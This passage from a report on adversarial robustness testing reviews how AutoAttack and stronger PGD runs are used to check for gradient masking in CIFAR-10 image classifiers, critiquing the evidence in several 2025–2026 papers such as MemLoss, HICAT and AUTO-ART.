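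Passing AutoAttack is the strongest evidence of robustness when the network has no random or unusual parts. Even then, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary, and invites researchers to submit better attacks.

### Checks in papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely use AutoAttack, but papers differ in what else they test. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) add a term to TRADES that reuses adversarial examples from the previous epoch. A small CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 49.79% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 48.84% for TRADES and 45.83% for PGD training. To check for gradient masking, they also ran stronger PGD attacks. Accuracy fell from 52.23% to 52.10% when they increased the number of steps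 from 40 to 1,000, and to 51.82% when they increased the number of starting points from one to 20.

These extra tests show only that PGD could not lower accuracy any further. On the networks whose accuracy collapsed in the 2020 re-test, a long attack on cross-entropy had still greatly overestimated accuracy under attack. The AutoAttack result is therefore better evidence that MemLoss does not rely on masking. It is less certain that MemLoss improves on TRADES, because the gain is less than 1 point, the comparison gives a single figure for each method, and Mahdi and colleagues chose when to stop training by testing on the same images they used for the final results.

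Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, also treat AutoAttack as the default test. Their method, HICAT, is meant to stop a network from relying on misleading backgrounds. They keep network designs, data and training schedules the same when comparing it with other methods. Testing with a stronger attack cannot replace this control, as the history of TRADES and early stopping shows.

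Some researchers test less to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses three attacks from AutoAttack on 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set, and reports accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. With that many images, chance can shift a result near 70% by about 1.6 points in either direction, which is more than the gain MemLoss reports.

In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) surveys nine sources on robustness testing and cites Li and colleagues as evidence against treating TRADES as safe by default. Talluri's software checks the FOSC before it runs attacks that need a lot of compute. Talluri also describes an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks by handling cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient.

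None of these checks covers changes that the test leaves out. The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses one norm and one limit, while MultiRobustBench tests networks against nine kinds of change, including L1, L2, recolouring and elastic distortion, at 20 strengths each. For leading CIFAR-10 networks, Talluri found that robustness to the worst of several kinds of change was 23.5 percentage points lower than average robustness across them.
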